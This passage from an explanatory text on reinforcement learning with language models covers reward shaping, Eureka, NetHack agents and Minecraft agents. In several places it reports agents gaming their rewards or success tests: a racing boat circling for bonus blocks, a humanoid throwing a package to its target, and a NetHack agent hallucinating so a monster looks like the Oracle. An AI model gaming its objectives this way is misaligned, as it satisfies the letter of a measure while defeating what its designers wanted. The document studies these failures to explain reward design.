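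A reward for success alone is hard to get wrong, but it gives the agent no guidance, as with the combination lock. Rewards for progress help, but an agent may collect them without finishing the task. DeepMind (2020) describes a case from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which an agent steering a boat in a racing game earned extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course. The agent learned to go in circles hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race.

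### Adding rewards without changing the best policy

Adding rewards to make a task easier to learn is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The designer picks any function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a score. At every step, the agent then receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

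where s is the state before the step, s′ is the state after it and γ is the discount factor.

These extra rewards mostly cancel out over an episode. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and the terms from later steps cancel in the same way. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the episode started. Every policy's return from that starting state shifts by the same amount, so the extra rewards don't change which policy is best.

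Suppose the potential is 1 while the agent carries a key and 0 otherwise, with γ at 0.9. Picking up the key adds 0.9 to the reward. Dropping it on the next step subtracts 1, which is 0.9 after discounting, so the agent gains nothing by doing both. With a plain bonus for each pickup, it could keep collecting reward by picking up and dropping the key forever. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, any other kind of change can make a worse policy score highest in some tasks.

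Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with potential-based shaping learns exactly as it would without shaping if its initial value estimates included the potential. A good potential therefore acts as prior knowledge. It gives the agent a rough idea of which states are promising, and experience can correct it. Most successful robot learning nevertheless uses shaping without the guarantee that potentials provide, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, and so does Eureka.

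### How Eureka searches for a reward

Unlike Motif, which turns a language model's preferences into a reward, Eureka has the model write code. The search works like this:

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that defines the available variables, such as fingertip positions.
2. It writes 16 reward programs. Some crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
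3. PPO trains a policy with each working program.
4. A separate measure of success, which people have written, scores each policy. The software keeps the program behind the best one.
5. The software summarises in text how each component of that program's reward changed during training. GPT-4 uses this summary to write 16 new versions of the program.

For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each, training as many as 400 policies in total.

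In one example from the paper, a robot hand has to rotate an object. The first version of the program added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the agent got more reward for keeping its fingers away. A revision replaced this with a term that is highest when the distance is zero. Another revision added a penalty for spinning the object too fast, but the penalty is largest just above the speed limit and almost zero at high speeds. The search can still work with odd code like this because it scores each program by how well the resulting policy performs.

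Jim Fan of Nvidia, one of the researchers, describes two nested loops in remarks quoted by The Decoder. GPT-4 refines the reward in the outer loop, and RL trains the controller in the inner one. The finished policy is an ordinary neural network that converts sensor readings into motor commands, so GPT-4 never controls the robot. One search takes about 80 programs from GPT-4, far fewer answers than SPRING needed for a single game of Crafter. This division of labour also suits both methods, since GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of code but not on moving fingers.

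### Results on 29 tasks

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot, including four-legged robots, a drone and pairs of human-like hands. The rewards for comparison came from the researchers who had designed the tasks. Eureka matched or beat them on 24 tasks, or 83%. (The paper's abstract says it outperformed them on 83%, but that figure includes ties.)

The average improvement was 52%, on a scale where training on the measure of success alone scores 0 and training on the human-written reward scores 1. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. The upper limit keeps a few very high scores from dominating the average, but because of the lower limit, any task where Eureka did worse than the measure of success alone counts as 0, no matter how much worse it did.

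The human-written rewards had an advantage in the comparison because PPO's settings had been tuned for them. Eureka also had an advantage, since it chose the best of hundreds of programs using the same measure that decided the final result. GPT-4 probably didn't copy the human rewards, because the tasks were released at about the time its training data ended, and the two sets of rewards were only weakly correlated.

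Revision and detailed feedback both improved Eureka's results. When GPT-4 wrote 32 programs at once with no revision, the best of them performed worse than the best from two rounds of 16. When the feedback contained only the measure of success, without the statistics for each component, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 lowered performance, but Eureka still matched or beat the human-written rewards on most of those nine tasks.

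The most striking result was a simulated five-fingered hand that could spin a pen for many cycles in a row. Eureka first wrote a reward for turning the pen to random orientations. After training on that task, the policy used the same reward to practise the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. A policy that skipped the first stage couldn't complete a single cycle. Earlier practice made success possible, as in Kinetix, but here people chose the two stages.

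### What people still have to supply

Eureka needs a fast simulator because each search trains hundreds of policies, which would be impractical on a physical robot. In simulation, one search took less than a day on eight A100 graphics processors. Eureka also needs the simulated environment's source code, or at least a list of the variables that describe the situation.

The measure of success is the hardest requirement to remove. For opening a cabinet, the measure checks whether the door has moved far enough, but a test for "run naturally" is much harder to write. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls reliance on a human-made measure a serious limitation and proposes a system, LEARN-Opt, to address it. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) also searches for rewards without such a measure, starting from a text description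 of how a simulated racing car should drive.

People can give Eureka feedback in words when no formula captures what they want. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic feedback with plain-language comments on how a simulated humanoid was running. The resulting gait was a bit slower than that of Eureka's best automatic policy, but a large majority of the 20 people who watched videos of both preferred it. The automatic search had been maximising speed, which was only part of what people cared about.

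### From the simulator to a real robot

A policy can also score well in a simulator by doing things that would fail on a real machine, such as overworking the motors. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) added two steps to address this. They instructed GPT-4 to include terms for safe and smooth movement in the reward, and they had it choose how much to vary the simulator's physics, such as ground friction, during training. Training across many versions of the physics makes a policy less dependent on any one of them being accurate.

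To set limits for these ranges, the software first changed one physical property at a time and recorded the values at which an initial policy still worked. GPT-4 then used its general knowledge to pick ranges within those limits. The researchers trained 16 final policies and tested them on a small four-legged robot, which had to walk along a five-metre track at 2 metres per second.

| Training set-up | Speed on the real robot (metres per second) |
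| --- | --- |
| Human-designed reward and physics ranges | 1.32 |
| Original Eureka | 0.00 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 policies | 1.66 |
| DrEureka, best policy | 1.83 |
| DrEureka's reward, physics not varied | 1.21 |
| DrEureka's reward, ranges chosen without the tested limits | 0.09 |

The original Eureka policy couldn't walk at all on the real robot. With DrEureka's reward, the robot reached 1.21 even without varied physics, so the safety terms seem to account for most of the improvement. The last row shows how much GPT-4 depended on the simulator tests. Without them, 15 of the 16 policies moved so jerkily and dangerously that they often triggered the robot's automatic power cut-off.

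DrEureka also trained a robot hand to rotate a cube. The best policy turned it nearly three times as far in 20 seconds as the human-designed one did. The average policy turned it about 1.4 times as far but dropped it sooner. Finding the best policy required testing all of them on the real hand, because DrEureka cannot predict which will transfer.

Finally, the team trained the four-legged robot to walk on a yoga ball, a task nobody had designed a reward for. It stayed on for an average of 15 seconds in the lab, loosely strapped to a person in case it fell. Outdoors, with its speed limited, it stayed on for more than four minutes.

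### How written rewards go wrong

A stronger language model does not make up for a success measure that omits part of the task. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) ran Eureka with GPT-5 on a task where a simulated humanoid had to walk behind a package and push it gently to a target. The humanoid learned to throw the package there instead. This counted as a success because the measure checked only where the package ended up, and the numerical feedback GPT-5 received contained no sign of the problem.

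Their own system uses GPT-5 to score videos of each policy on every part of the instruction and revise the reward accordingly. On four humanoid tasks, it succeeded about as often as Eureka but followed the instructions more closely. The second finding is less certain because another language model, GPT-4.1, graded how well the policies followed instructions. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks, both systems did well on both measures, but only the new system learned to plug in a charger.

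Small mistakes in a reward can also stop an agent from finishing the task. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write shaping rewards for small grid worlds. One program gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, so the agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. Other programs misused the simulator's code, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for actions.

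| Task | No shaping | First program written | After up to three revisions | Human-written shaping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find a key, unlock a door, reach a goal | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Search a corridor of rooms with a key | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Cross a gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Find the way through four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

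Shaping helped enormously on the first two tasks, which require several steps in order, but the agent did better without it on the other two. The 58.3% in the first row is an average over programs whose results varied widely. Nearly all of that variation came from differences between the programs the model wrote rather than from luck in training, which is a good reason to write 16 candidates, as Eureka does.

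Programs improve after revision partly because the revision prompts listed common errors in reward design, which the first prompt did not. When Wang and colleagues gave the model only success rates and average rewards, revised programs reached 11.5% on the corridor task. When they added the general list of errors, without diagnosing the particular program, this rose to 70.7%. They then put the same guidance in the first prompt and tested three models, including Claude Opus 5, on two tasks. None of the six differences between first and revised programs was statistically reliable. A first program written with this guidance may therefore be about as good as a revised one.

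Choosing among reward programs is also difficult early in training. In *RHyVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared rewards by briefly continuing the same policy's training with each one. The rankings were unreliable while the policy was weak, because it rarely reached the situations where the rewards differed. The best reward could also change as the policy improved. When a robot arm learned to open a cabinet, starting with a detailed reward and then switching to one closer to the real goal raised peak success from 0.215 to 0.389. The same schedule helped with two sets of rewards from language models, but by very different amounts, so no single switching time is likely to suit every task.

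*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a trade-off in adding components to a reward. Each component is something else the policy can exploit, whereas a sparse reward leaves more room for unexpected solutions, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against a human champion.

### Turning a plan into a potential

Potential-based shaping avoids the endless loops, and a language model can supply the potential. In *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had language models plan in a simplified version of a task, then rewarded an RL agent for following the plan in the full version. Because the reward is potential-based, a bad plan can slow learning but can't change which policy is best.

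The first of two simplifications removed chance from the task but kept every individual movement. Four language models planned this way in three small grid worlds, and only two of the 12 pairings of model and world produced a working plan. Adding a checker that rejected impossible moves helped, but only GPT-3.5 then solved the task with a key and a door.

The second simplification kept only the main steps, such as picking up a key and opening a door. The potential was the number of planned steps the agent had completed. The paper's formula omits the discount, which technically loses the guarantee. In the earlier key example, picking up the key and dropping it would then earn 0.1 each time. Language models often produced complete plans at this level of detail without a checker, and agents guided by these plans learned much faster than agents without shaping in all three test games. Even a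 plan with one correct step out of four or five sped up learning, whereas incomplete lists of individual movements did not.

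## NetHack: knowing the game and being able to win it

NetHack is a dungeon game first released in 1987. It is a good test of how useful written knowledge is, because players have written down nearly everything known about it. The source code is public, and a large wiki covers the monsters, items and traps. Language models trained on internet text can therefore answer many questions about NetHack, but until 2026 they played it very badly.

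The game runs in a text terminal, where letters and punctuation marks stand for monsters, walls and objects. As *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) explains, the route to victory is simple to describe. The player goes down to the bottom of the dungeon, takes the Amulet of Yendor from a high priest and carries it back up to the exit. The player then travels through the Elemental Planes to the Astral Plane, finds the right god's altar and offers the Amulet there. The god grants the player immortality, so players call winning "ascending".

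Death in NetHack is permanent, and every game generates a new dungeon. The game also shuffles the appearance of its potions and scrolls, so a bubbly potion that heals the character in one game may cause blindness in the next. A winning game usually lasts tens of thousands of turns and takes even more key presses, because many key presses, such as those for looking through the inventory, don't use a turn.

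The cockatrice, one of NetHack's monsters, shows why knowledge of the game matters. A character who punches it with bare hands turns to stone, which ends the game. A player who has read about cockatrices uses a weapon, and an experienced one may put on gloves and wield a dead cockatrice as a club. A standalone RL agent can learn about the danger only by dying from it, probably many times, and it meets a cockatrice only in games that have already gone fairly well.

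### Hand-written bots against neural networks

In 2021 NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, hosted a NetHack contest open to any kind of program (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, 2022). The organisers ranked entries by how often they won the game, then by median score. No program came close to winning, so median score decided the contest. The best hand-written bot's median score was nearly three times that of the best neural one.

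The winner, AutoAscend, is a collection of routines for jobs such as fighting, exploring and solving the game's box-pushing puzzles, with rules for switching between them. A programmer can put a lot of knowledge into a few lines of such a bot. For example, a god will usually heal a character who prays when close to death, but may punish one who has prayed too recently. A programmer can handle this by checking the character's health and counting the turns since the last prayer. An RL agent has to discover that one command out of nearly a hundred saves its life in rare circumstances and can make matters worse in others.

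The reward makes learning harder because NetHack gives points for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper, but few or none for the preparation that keeps a character alive later. The length of the game also makes credit assignment much harder.

The contest fits the claim that standalone agents lack knowledge, but it doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge. AutoAscend also had a reliable memory and a ready-made division of the game into subtasks, and the neural agents had to learn both. In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) recorded AutoAscend's games, including which routine was active at each moment, and trained networks to imitate it. Networks trained to predict both the active routine and the next key press did better than those trained to predict only the key press, so the division into subtasks helped by itself. But even larger networks trained on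 more recordings still played worse than AutoAscend.

RL can also destroy knowledge that an agent already has. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, where they took a network that had learned NetHack by imitation and trained it further with RL. At first such an agent spends most of its time in the early part of the dungeon. The updates that improve its play there also alter the weights it needs further down, so it has forgotten how to play the deeper levels by the time it reaches them. Methods that preserve the original behaviour during RL prevented much of this forgetting and raised the best neural score with a human monk as the character from about 5,000 points to over 10,000.

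Earlier training can give an agent its first successes, as it did in Kinetix, but in NetHack the agent must also retain the skills it learned until it reaches the situations where they matter.

Hand-written programs had already won the game, though not in this contest. NetHackWiki's *Bot* page dates the first win by a bot to January 25, 2015. A second bot won in 2019 with a tourist, one of the weakest characters. According to Ryan and colleagues, it won by predicting the game's random numbers, a trick that a patch soon blocked. Both bots played an older version of NetHack. The contest also assigned characters at random, so a bot could not specialise in a strong one.

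### Rewards from a language model's preferences

Motif brought a language model into the game without letting it play. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used the short messages that appear at the top of NetHack's screen, such as a report that a door has opened or a monster has died. Their method has three stages:

1. The researchers collect messages from games played by earlier agents. They show them in pairs to Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, and prompt it to pick the one that suggests better play. It may also express no preference.
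2. A small network, the reward model, learns to give each message a number that agrees with these choices.
3. An RL agent plays the game and receives the reward model's number whenever a message appears.

The second stage uses a standard formula for turning comparisons into scores. If the reward model gives two messages the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that the language model prefers the first is

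P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

If the scores are 2 and 0.5, the predicted probability that the language model picked the first message is about 82%. The training loss is −ln of the probability the network gave to the actual choice, so it is 0.20 if the language model picked the first message and 1.70 if it picked the second. Over many pairs, training raises the scores of the messages the language model picked and lowers the others.

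A reward like this can lead to the loops described in the section on Eureka, since an agent could keep opening and closing the same door. Motif therefore divides the reward by a power of the number of times the message has already appeared in the episode, and sets rewards below a threshold to zero. Neither step gives the guarantee that potential-based shaping does, but repeating one message soon brings little reward.

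The agent trained only on Motif's reward got a higher game score than an agent trained directly on the score, and training on both rewards did better still. Motif's reward can help more than the score because the score gives little guidance early on. Opening a door, for example, earns no points, but the language model tends to prefer the message about it, probably because doors lead to places where the agent can earn points. Klissarov and colleagues compare this to a value function, which also gives credit for a situation before it leads to a reward.

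The language model did this by comparing single-line messages, without seeing the map. It made all its comparisons before RL began, so it didn't slow down the agent's training. A reward program like Eureka's would need a variable that measures how sensibly the agent is playing, and NetHack has no convenient one. Comparing messages avoids having to define it.

One of Motif's tasks was to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. Earlier agents had made no progress on this without human demonstrations. Motif's agent succeeded, but often without going near her. It waited until it met a certain mould-like monster, killed it and ate the remains, which cause hallucinations. A hallucinating character sees monsters as random other creatures, so the agent then stayed next to a monster, without attacking it, until the monster happened to look like the Oracle. This counted as success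 because the test checked only what was on the screen.

As with the humanoid that threw its package to the target, the measure of success left out part of the task. But the trick also depended on combining the two rewards. The reward for finding the Oracle almost never arrives, so by itself it could hardly have taught such an elaborate trick. Motif's reward kept the agent alive and busy long enough to stumble on the trick, but would not have particularly encouraged it otherwise. Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, and it means that checking each reward separately is not enough to rule out such behaviour.

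### Composing skills

Motif trains one policy for one style of play. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to train separate skills that a language model can combine. People described five skills: exploring a level, going down, going up, trading with shopkeepers and using altars to learn about items. For each skill, a language model judged which messages better fitted its description, and these comparisons produced a reward, as in Motif. A language model also wrote code that determines when each skill can start and when it should stop. RL then trained the skills.

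After that, a person can describe a new task, such as finding a shop and selling something there. The language model writes a short program that calls the skills in a suitable order, and the agent runs it without more training. This method did better on multi-part tasks than the others tested, including agents trained specifically for each task.

The arrangement resembles SayCan, but the language model makes its choices once, in code, instead of scoring every skill at every step. Like SayCan, it is limited to the skills on its list. The five skills cover only a small part of what winning requires, and none of the test tasks came close to ascending.

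### Models that know the rules and die anyway

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) has language models play six games directly, including the text version of Crafter. NetHack is the hardest. Its in-game score was not a good measure of how close a model came to winning, so *BALROG* uses a new measure based on records of human play. For each dungeon level and each experience level (a measure of the character's strength), the researchers calculated how often people who reached it went on to win. An agent's progress is the higher of the two figures for the levels it reached.

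Suppose 1,000 people reached a certain depth and 20 of them eventually won. An agent that dies at that depth scores 2%, unless its experience level earns it a higher score.

A score of 2% doesn't mean that the agent got a fiftieth of the way through the dungeon or had a 2% chance of winning. People who reach a deep level have usually prepared for it, whereas an agent can get the same credit by running straight down the stairs with a weak character that is about to die. The score is still more informative than the number of wins, which would have been zero for every model of the time.

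At the end of 2024, the best model on NetHack was OpenAI's o1-preview, with average progress of about 1.5%. When Paglieri and colleagues quizzed models about the game, the models could explain, for instance, why eating rotten food is dangerous, but the same models ate rotten food while playing and died of it. Lack of information was therefore not the main problem. Some models also did worse when they received a picture of the screen along with the text.

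A quiz question names the danger, but during play the model has to notice it unprompted. It must connect a corpse in a list of objects with the number of turns since the monster died, while its character is hungry and under attack. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (Jeurissen, Perez-Liebana and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar difficulty. Its agent, which used GPT-4 to choose from ready-made skills, handled detailed instructions fairly well. It did much worse when told simply to play the game, and remained well behind AutoAscend.

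So the second half of the case for language models, that they supply the missing knowledge, was only partly true in 2024. The models had the knowledge but didn't reliably use it when it mattered. Motif may have worked better despite using a weaker model because it required less of that model. The model only had to judge which of two messages was better news, which is close to answering a quiz question, and RL handled choosing the actions.

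### From 12.56% to a win

In January 2026 the blogger Kenny returned to the question in a *Vaguely Aligned* post called "It's 2026. Can LLMs Play Nethack Yet?" Kenny had played on and off for years without ever winning, and built a new harness to test whether current models could. The best run reached 12.56% on BALROG's measure, meaning that about one in eight people who got that far went on to win. That was roughly eight times the average of the best model in 2024, though comparing a best run with an average overstates the improvement. The newer models were still poor at tracking where things were on the map, and they showed little strategy beyond the next few moves.

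Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won the game. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that the model ascended on September 21, after 37,140 turns, on its third attempt. Its first attempt had come close. As far as Kenny could determine, no agent built on a language model had ascended before. Hardfought, a public NetHack server, hosted the game and published a record of it.

Kenny had expected to get there by carefully designing the harness by hand. Instead, Astra built the harness itself, and Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the code. The design addresses several of the earlier complaints about language-model agents:

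- The model receives the terminal screen with some added structure.
- It can send several actions at once, with safeguards against blindly repeating a key while something dangerous happens.
- Helper programs take care of tedious jobs.
- Notes in files replace one enormous conversation.

The helper programs do some of the work that AutoAscend's programmers did by hand in 2021. Batching actions and keeping written notes also make such a long game more practical, because the model doesn't have to process the whole history at every step.

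It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the harness, because both changed between January and September. Nobody has published a run of Astra with the January harness, or of a January model with the new one. But Astra wrote the new harness, so even the improvement that came from the harness partly reflects the model's ability.

Kenny describes the game as open-book, "including the source", so Astra could consult NetHack's own code as well as what it had learned in training. The win is therefore weak evidence of how much the model could have done from memory, and an agent without access to the code might have played worse. Still, it would be strange to call that access cheating. Ryan and colleagues describe reading the source as close to a rite of passage for human enthusiasts, because the game explains so little.

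NetHack's source code contains the rules, such as what a monster's attack does or how prayer works, but not the map of a newly generated dungeon. The 2019 bot went further and used the random-number generator to predict what would happen next, which let it win extremely fast. A game that lasted 37,140 turns doesn't appear to have used that kind of exploit.

BALROG showed that knowing the rules had not been enough for earlier models either. Kenny likewise says that a model can correctly explain how to manage an inventory or handle a monster in NetHack and then fail to do it. Looking things up can fill gaps in a model's knowledge, but Astra still had to notice when a rule applied and act on it, over tens of thousands of turns in which one serious mistake would have ended the game.

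One win in three attempts shows that a language model can beat NetHack, but it is much weaker evidence of how often one will. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the result is compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 1% to more than 80%. The chance may also have changed between attempts if Astra improved its harness or notes along the way.

Astra's character, a dwarven Valkyrie, also helped. Luxidream writes in *How to win really fast*, a speedrunning guide on the NetHack wiki, that this character has "virtually unequaled starting stats". A strong fighter can survive early mistakes that would kill a tourist or an archaeologist. The programs in the 2021 contest had to play whatever character they got, so their scores aren't directly comparable with Astra's win. A fairer comparison would have Astra play a few dozen games with random characters.

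### Searching for a winning path

In November 2026 Ryan and colleagues reported a far higher success rate using a different approach. Their company's search software, Antithesis, found a way to win on nearly 80% of NetHack seeds within five minutes, and the median time for successful searches was under two minutes. A seed is the number from which the game generates its dungeon and dice rolls.

They dismiss the earlier wins by bots and language models as narrow and dependent on lucky seeds and easy characters. The point about characters is fair, but the comparison with Astra is misleading because finding a winning path is much easier than winning on the first try.

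The difference is that Antithesis can return to an earlier state after a death. *What is Antithesis?* explains that the software runs programs in a fully deterministic simulation, so a user can rewind to any earlier moment, change the inputs and see what happens instead. According to Jane Street's *getting from tested to battle tested*, when the search reaches an interesting state, it can later return to it and try another approach.

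Both accounts describe the product in general, not the NetHack runs. But Ryan and colleagues write that they considered deterministic execution the bare minimum for beating NetHack, so their search very probably returned to earlier states in the same way. This would let it resume from a point before the character died.

Suppose a game contains 20 dangerous moments and the player has an even chance of surviving each one. A player who has to start again after every death must survive all 20 in a row, which happens in one game in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. That is the same as the chance of opening the combination lock at random. A player who can return to the moment before each danger needs two tries per danger on average, or about 40 in total.

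In a real game, a character may be doomed long before it dies, for example because it went too deep with poor armour. Going back one step doesn't help then, so the search has to identify which earlier states are worth returning to. Ryan and colleagues describe giving the software a partial description of a task and letting search fill in the rest, and they report that capable AI agents can use it to beat NetHack in 30 seconds. The search itself needs no knowledge of the game, but the description can supply some, including strategy.

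Such a search produces a sequence of key presses for one seed. On another seed, the same keys would walk the character into a wall. A policy like AutoAscend's, or an agent like Astra, responds to whatever the dungeon contains. Astra also couldn't undo a death, because it was playing on a remote server.

RL researchers have turned such paths into policies before. In *First Return, Then Explore* (2021), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues saved promising states of Montezuma's Revenge and other Atari games, returned to them and explored further from there. This solved the problem of rare rewards, which earlier agents had failed to solve. They then used the winning paths as demonstrations to train a policy that could cope with random variations. Something similar might work in NetHack, but the policy would have to handle new dungeons as well as small disturbances.

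Ryan and colleagues also have a commercial interest in the result, since Antithesis sells companies software for finding and diagnosing bugs. Searching for a rare bug is similar to searching for a win in NetHack, because an engineer needs only one path to the failure and can discard every other attempt. The 80% figure is a useful measure of the ability to find such a path. To compare it with Astra's one win in three, we would also need to know how many times the character died during those two minutes.

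## Minecraft: from the first diamond to the Ender Dragon

In Minecraft, the player starts with no tools or materials in a newly generated world made of blocks. The player breaks blocks to collect materials, then turns them into tools. Unlike Crafter's small flat map, this world is three-dimensional and practically infinite. The game also has an ending of sorts, reached by killing the Ender Dragon.

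For years, RL researchers aimed to obtain a single diamond, a goal much earlier in the game than the Ender Dragon. To reach it, a player collects or crafts 12 items: a log, planks, sticks, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and finally the diamond. Experienced players need about 20 minutes.

Killing the dragon takes far longer. The player builds a portal out of obsidian and goes through it to the Nether, a dimension full of lava. Creatures called blazes there drop rods, which the player grinds into powder, and tall creatures called Endermen drop pearls. The player combines powder with a pearl to make an Eye of Ender. When thrown, an eye flies toward an underground stronghold, which contains a second portal. Placing twelve eyes in that portal's frame opens the way to the End, where the dragon lives. Ten crystals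 on tall pillars heal the dragon, so the player normally destroys them first.

Agents that have attempted parts of this chain differed widely in what they observed, from only the screen to exact coordinates in text, and in how they acted, from pressing keys to writing programs. These differences matter at least as much as whether an agent used a language model.

### Learning the controls from video

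A person plays Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard, and the game runs at 20 steps per second. Breaking one log by hand takes 60 attack actions in a row. An agent that attacks with probability 0.5 at each step has a 1 in 2⁶⁰ chance of doing this, or about one in a billion billion, compared with one in a million for the combination lock. Even an agent that attacks with probability 0.95 at each step gets the log in only about 5% of its tries. Crafting is also awkward, because the player has to drag items into the right menu slots.

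Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, gave an agent these controls and had it learn from online videos of people playing. Videos don't record which keys the player pressed, so the team at OpenAI worked in stages:

1. Contractors played for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements.
2. A network learned to infer each action from the images before and after it. On recordings it had not trained on, it got 90.6% of key presses right.
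3. This network labelled about 70,000 hours of online video with the actions it inferred.
4. A second network learned to predict each action from the earlier images alone. This network is the policy.

The first network has a much easier job than a policy, which has to choose an action before seeing its result. The network can use later frames, so if a block in the middle of the screen is about to break, it can infer that the player is attacking it. Baker and colleagues found that about 100 hours of recordings would have been nearly enough to train this network, so a small amount of expensive data made it possible to use a huge amount of free data.

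The policy learned to chop down trees and sometimes made crafting tables, averaging 0.19 per hour of play compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Smaller versions made no crafting tables until they had trained on more than 5,000 hours of video.

The team then trained the policy further on videos of the opening minutes of games, and finally used RL to train it to get a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. The agent earned a reward for each item along the way. RL ran for about 1.3 million episodes, or more than 20 years of play. The table gives the share of games in which players got each item in that time limit.

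| Player | Iron pickaxe | Diamond | Diamond pickaxe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video training, then RL | over 80% | almost 20% | 2.5% |
| Experienced people | 57% | 15% | 12% |

The RL agent without the video training earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. This is some of the clearest evidence that prior knowledge helps, because the game, rewards and controls were the same with and without the video training.

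Two other comparisons show how the knowledge helped. Without the extra training on opening minutes, the agent learned to build a furnace but never learned to smelt iron in it, probably because it almost never tried. When RL could change the policy freely, progress stopped after about 100,000 episodes, apparently because the agent forgot later skills while practising earlier ones, as in the NetHack experiments. A penalty for moving away from the original policy prevented this.

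The agent began RL already acting roughly as human players do, including holding down the attack key. It hadn't learned this from text, though, and it could not read a plan or follow an instruction.

### A diamond without human data

Baker and colleagues describe such tasks as "impossible to learn from scratch via reinforcement learning". Within a year, DreamerV3 had found diamonds from scratch, though with easier controls. This is the agent whose performance did not drop when *Mars* changed Crafter's survival and crafting rules. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced it, and *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2025.

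DreamerV3 has three networks. The world model compresses each image into a short code, and predicts the next code and the reward from the action taken. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a value function. They train together in a cycle:

1. The actor plays the game, and the software stores what happens.
2. The world model trains on the stored play. It learns to predict what comes next and to rebuild each image from its code.
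3. Starting from stored moments, the actor plays on for 16 steps inside the world model, while the critic estimates the return from everything after that.
4. The actor's policy shifts toward actions that turned out better than the critic expected.

Unlike PPO, the world model can learn from play that earns no reward, because it learns how the game responds to actions. When Hafner and colleagues tested how much this matters on 14 tasks, DreamerV3's performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct the images, and much less on using rewards to shape the codes.

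In Minecraft, every agent they trained found a diamond within 100 million steps. That is about 58 days of play at the game's normal speed, but training took nine days on one graphics processor. The video training had taken about nine days on 720 processors, before any reinforcement learning. Each episode lasted at most 30 minutes and took place in a new world, so an agent couldn't succeed by memorising a route, as the CoinRun agents did when trained on small sets of levels.

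Hafner and colleagues trained an agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without demonstrations, using the same settings as for their other tasks, more than 150 in all. This is the main counterexample to the claim that learning from scratch cannot solve such complex tasks. But the design of the task helped the agent, which, according to Scientific American, received a reward of 1 for each of the 12 steps toward a diamond.

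Those intermediate rewards were probably necessary. The 16 predicted steps cover less than a second of play, so the actor can learn about later rewards only through the critic's estimates. With a discount factor of 0.997, a reward one minute (1,200 steps) away counts for under 3% of its value (0.997¹²⁰⁰). A diamond 20 minutes away would count for less than 10⁻³¹ of its value, so an agent rewarded only for the diamond would have had almost no incentive to collect a log at the start of the game.

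DreamerV3 also had easier controls. It used the actions from a series of research competitions, in which crafting an item takes one command instead of a series of mouse movements. Hafner and colleagues also made blocks break faster, as in some earlier work, because breaking a block normally requires holding a key down, and a policy that picks each action with some randomness has trouble doing that for long.

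DreamerV3's easier controls explain a good part of why it did better than the failed run in *Video PreTraining*. Other RL algorithms that Hafner and colleagues tested in Minecraft got as far as the iron pickaxe, while the *Video PreTraining* agent, which used real mouse and keyboard controls, never reliably collected logs. DreamerV3's progress from the iron pickaxe to the diamond is better evidence for its method, because none of the other algorithms reached the diamond.

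The two diamond results are hard to compare directly because they measure different things. Baker and colleagues' agent found a diamond in nearly a fifth of its games. Hafner and colleagues counted the training runs in which an agent found at least one diamond, and each run included thousands of games.

A later version, Dreamer 4, went back to the mouse and keyboard. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes how it first learns from recordings of human play and then improves by RL inside its world model. The model's accuracy therefore matters more, because the agent can learn tricks there that fail in the real game. Earlier world models of Minecraft changed the item in the player's hand or generated buildings that nobody had built. Dreamer 4's model reproduces a wide range of the game's mechanics and runs fast enough for a person to play inside it. However, the agent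 no longer learns from scratch, and during tests a sequence of prompts guides it through the intermediate tasks.

### Programs in place of key presses

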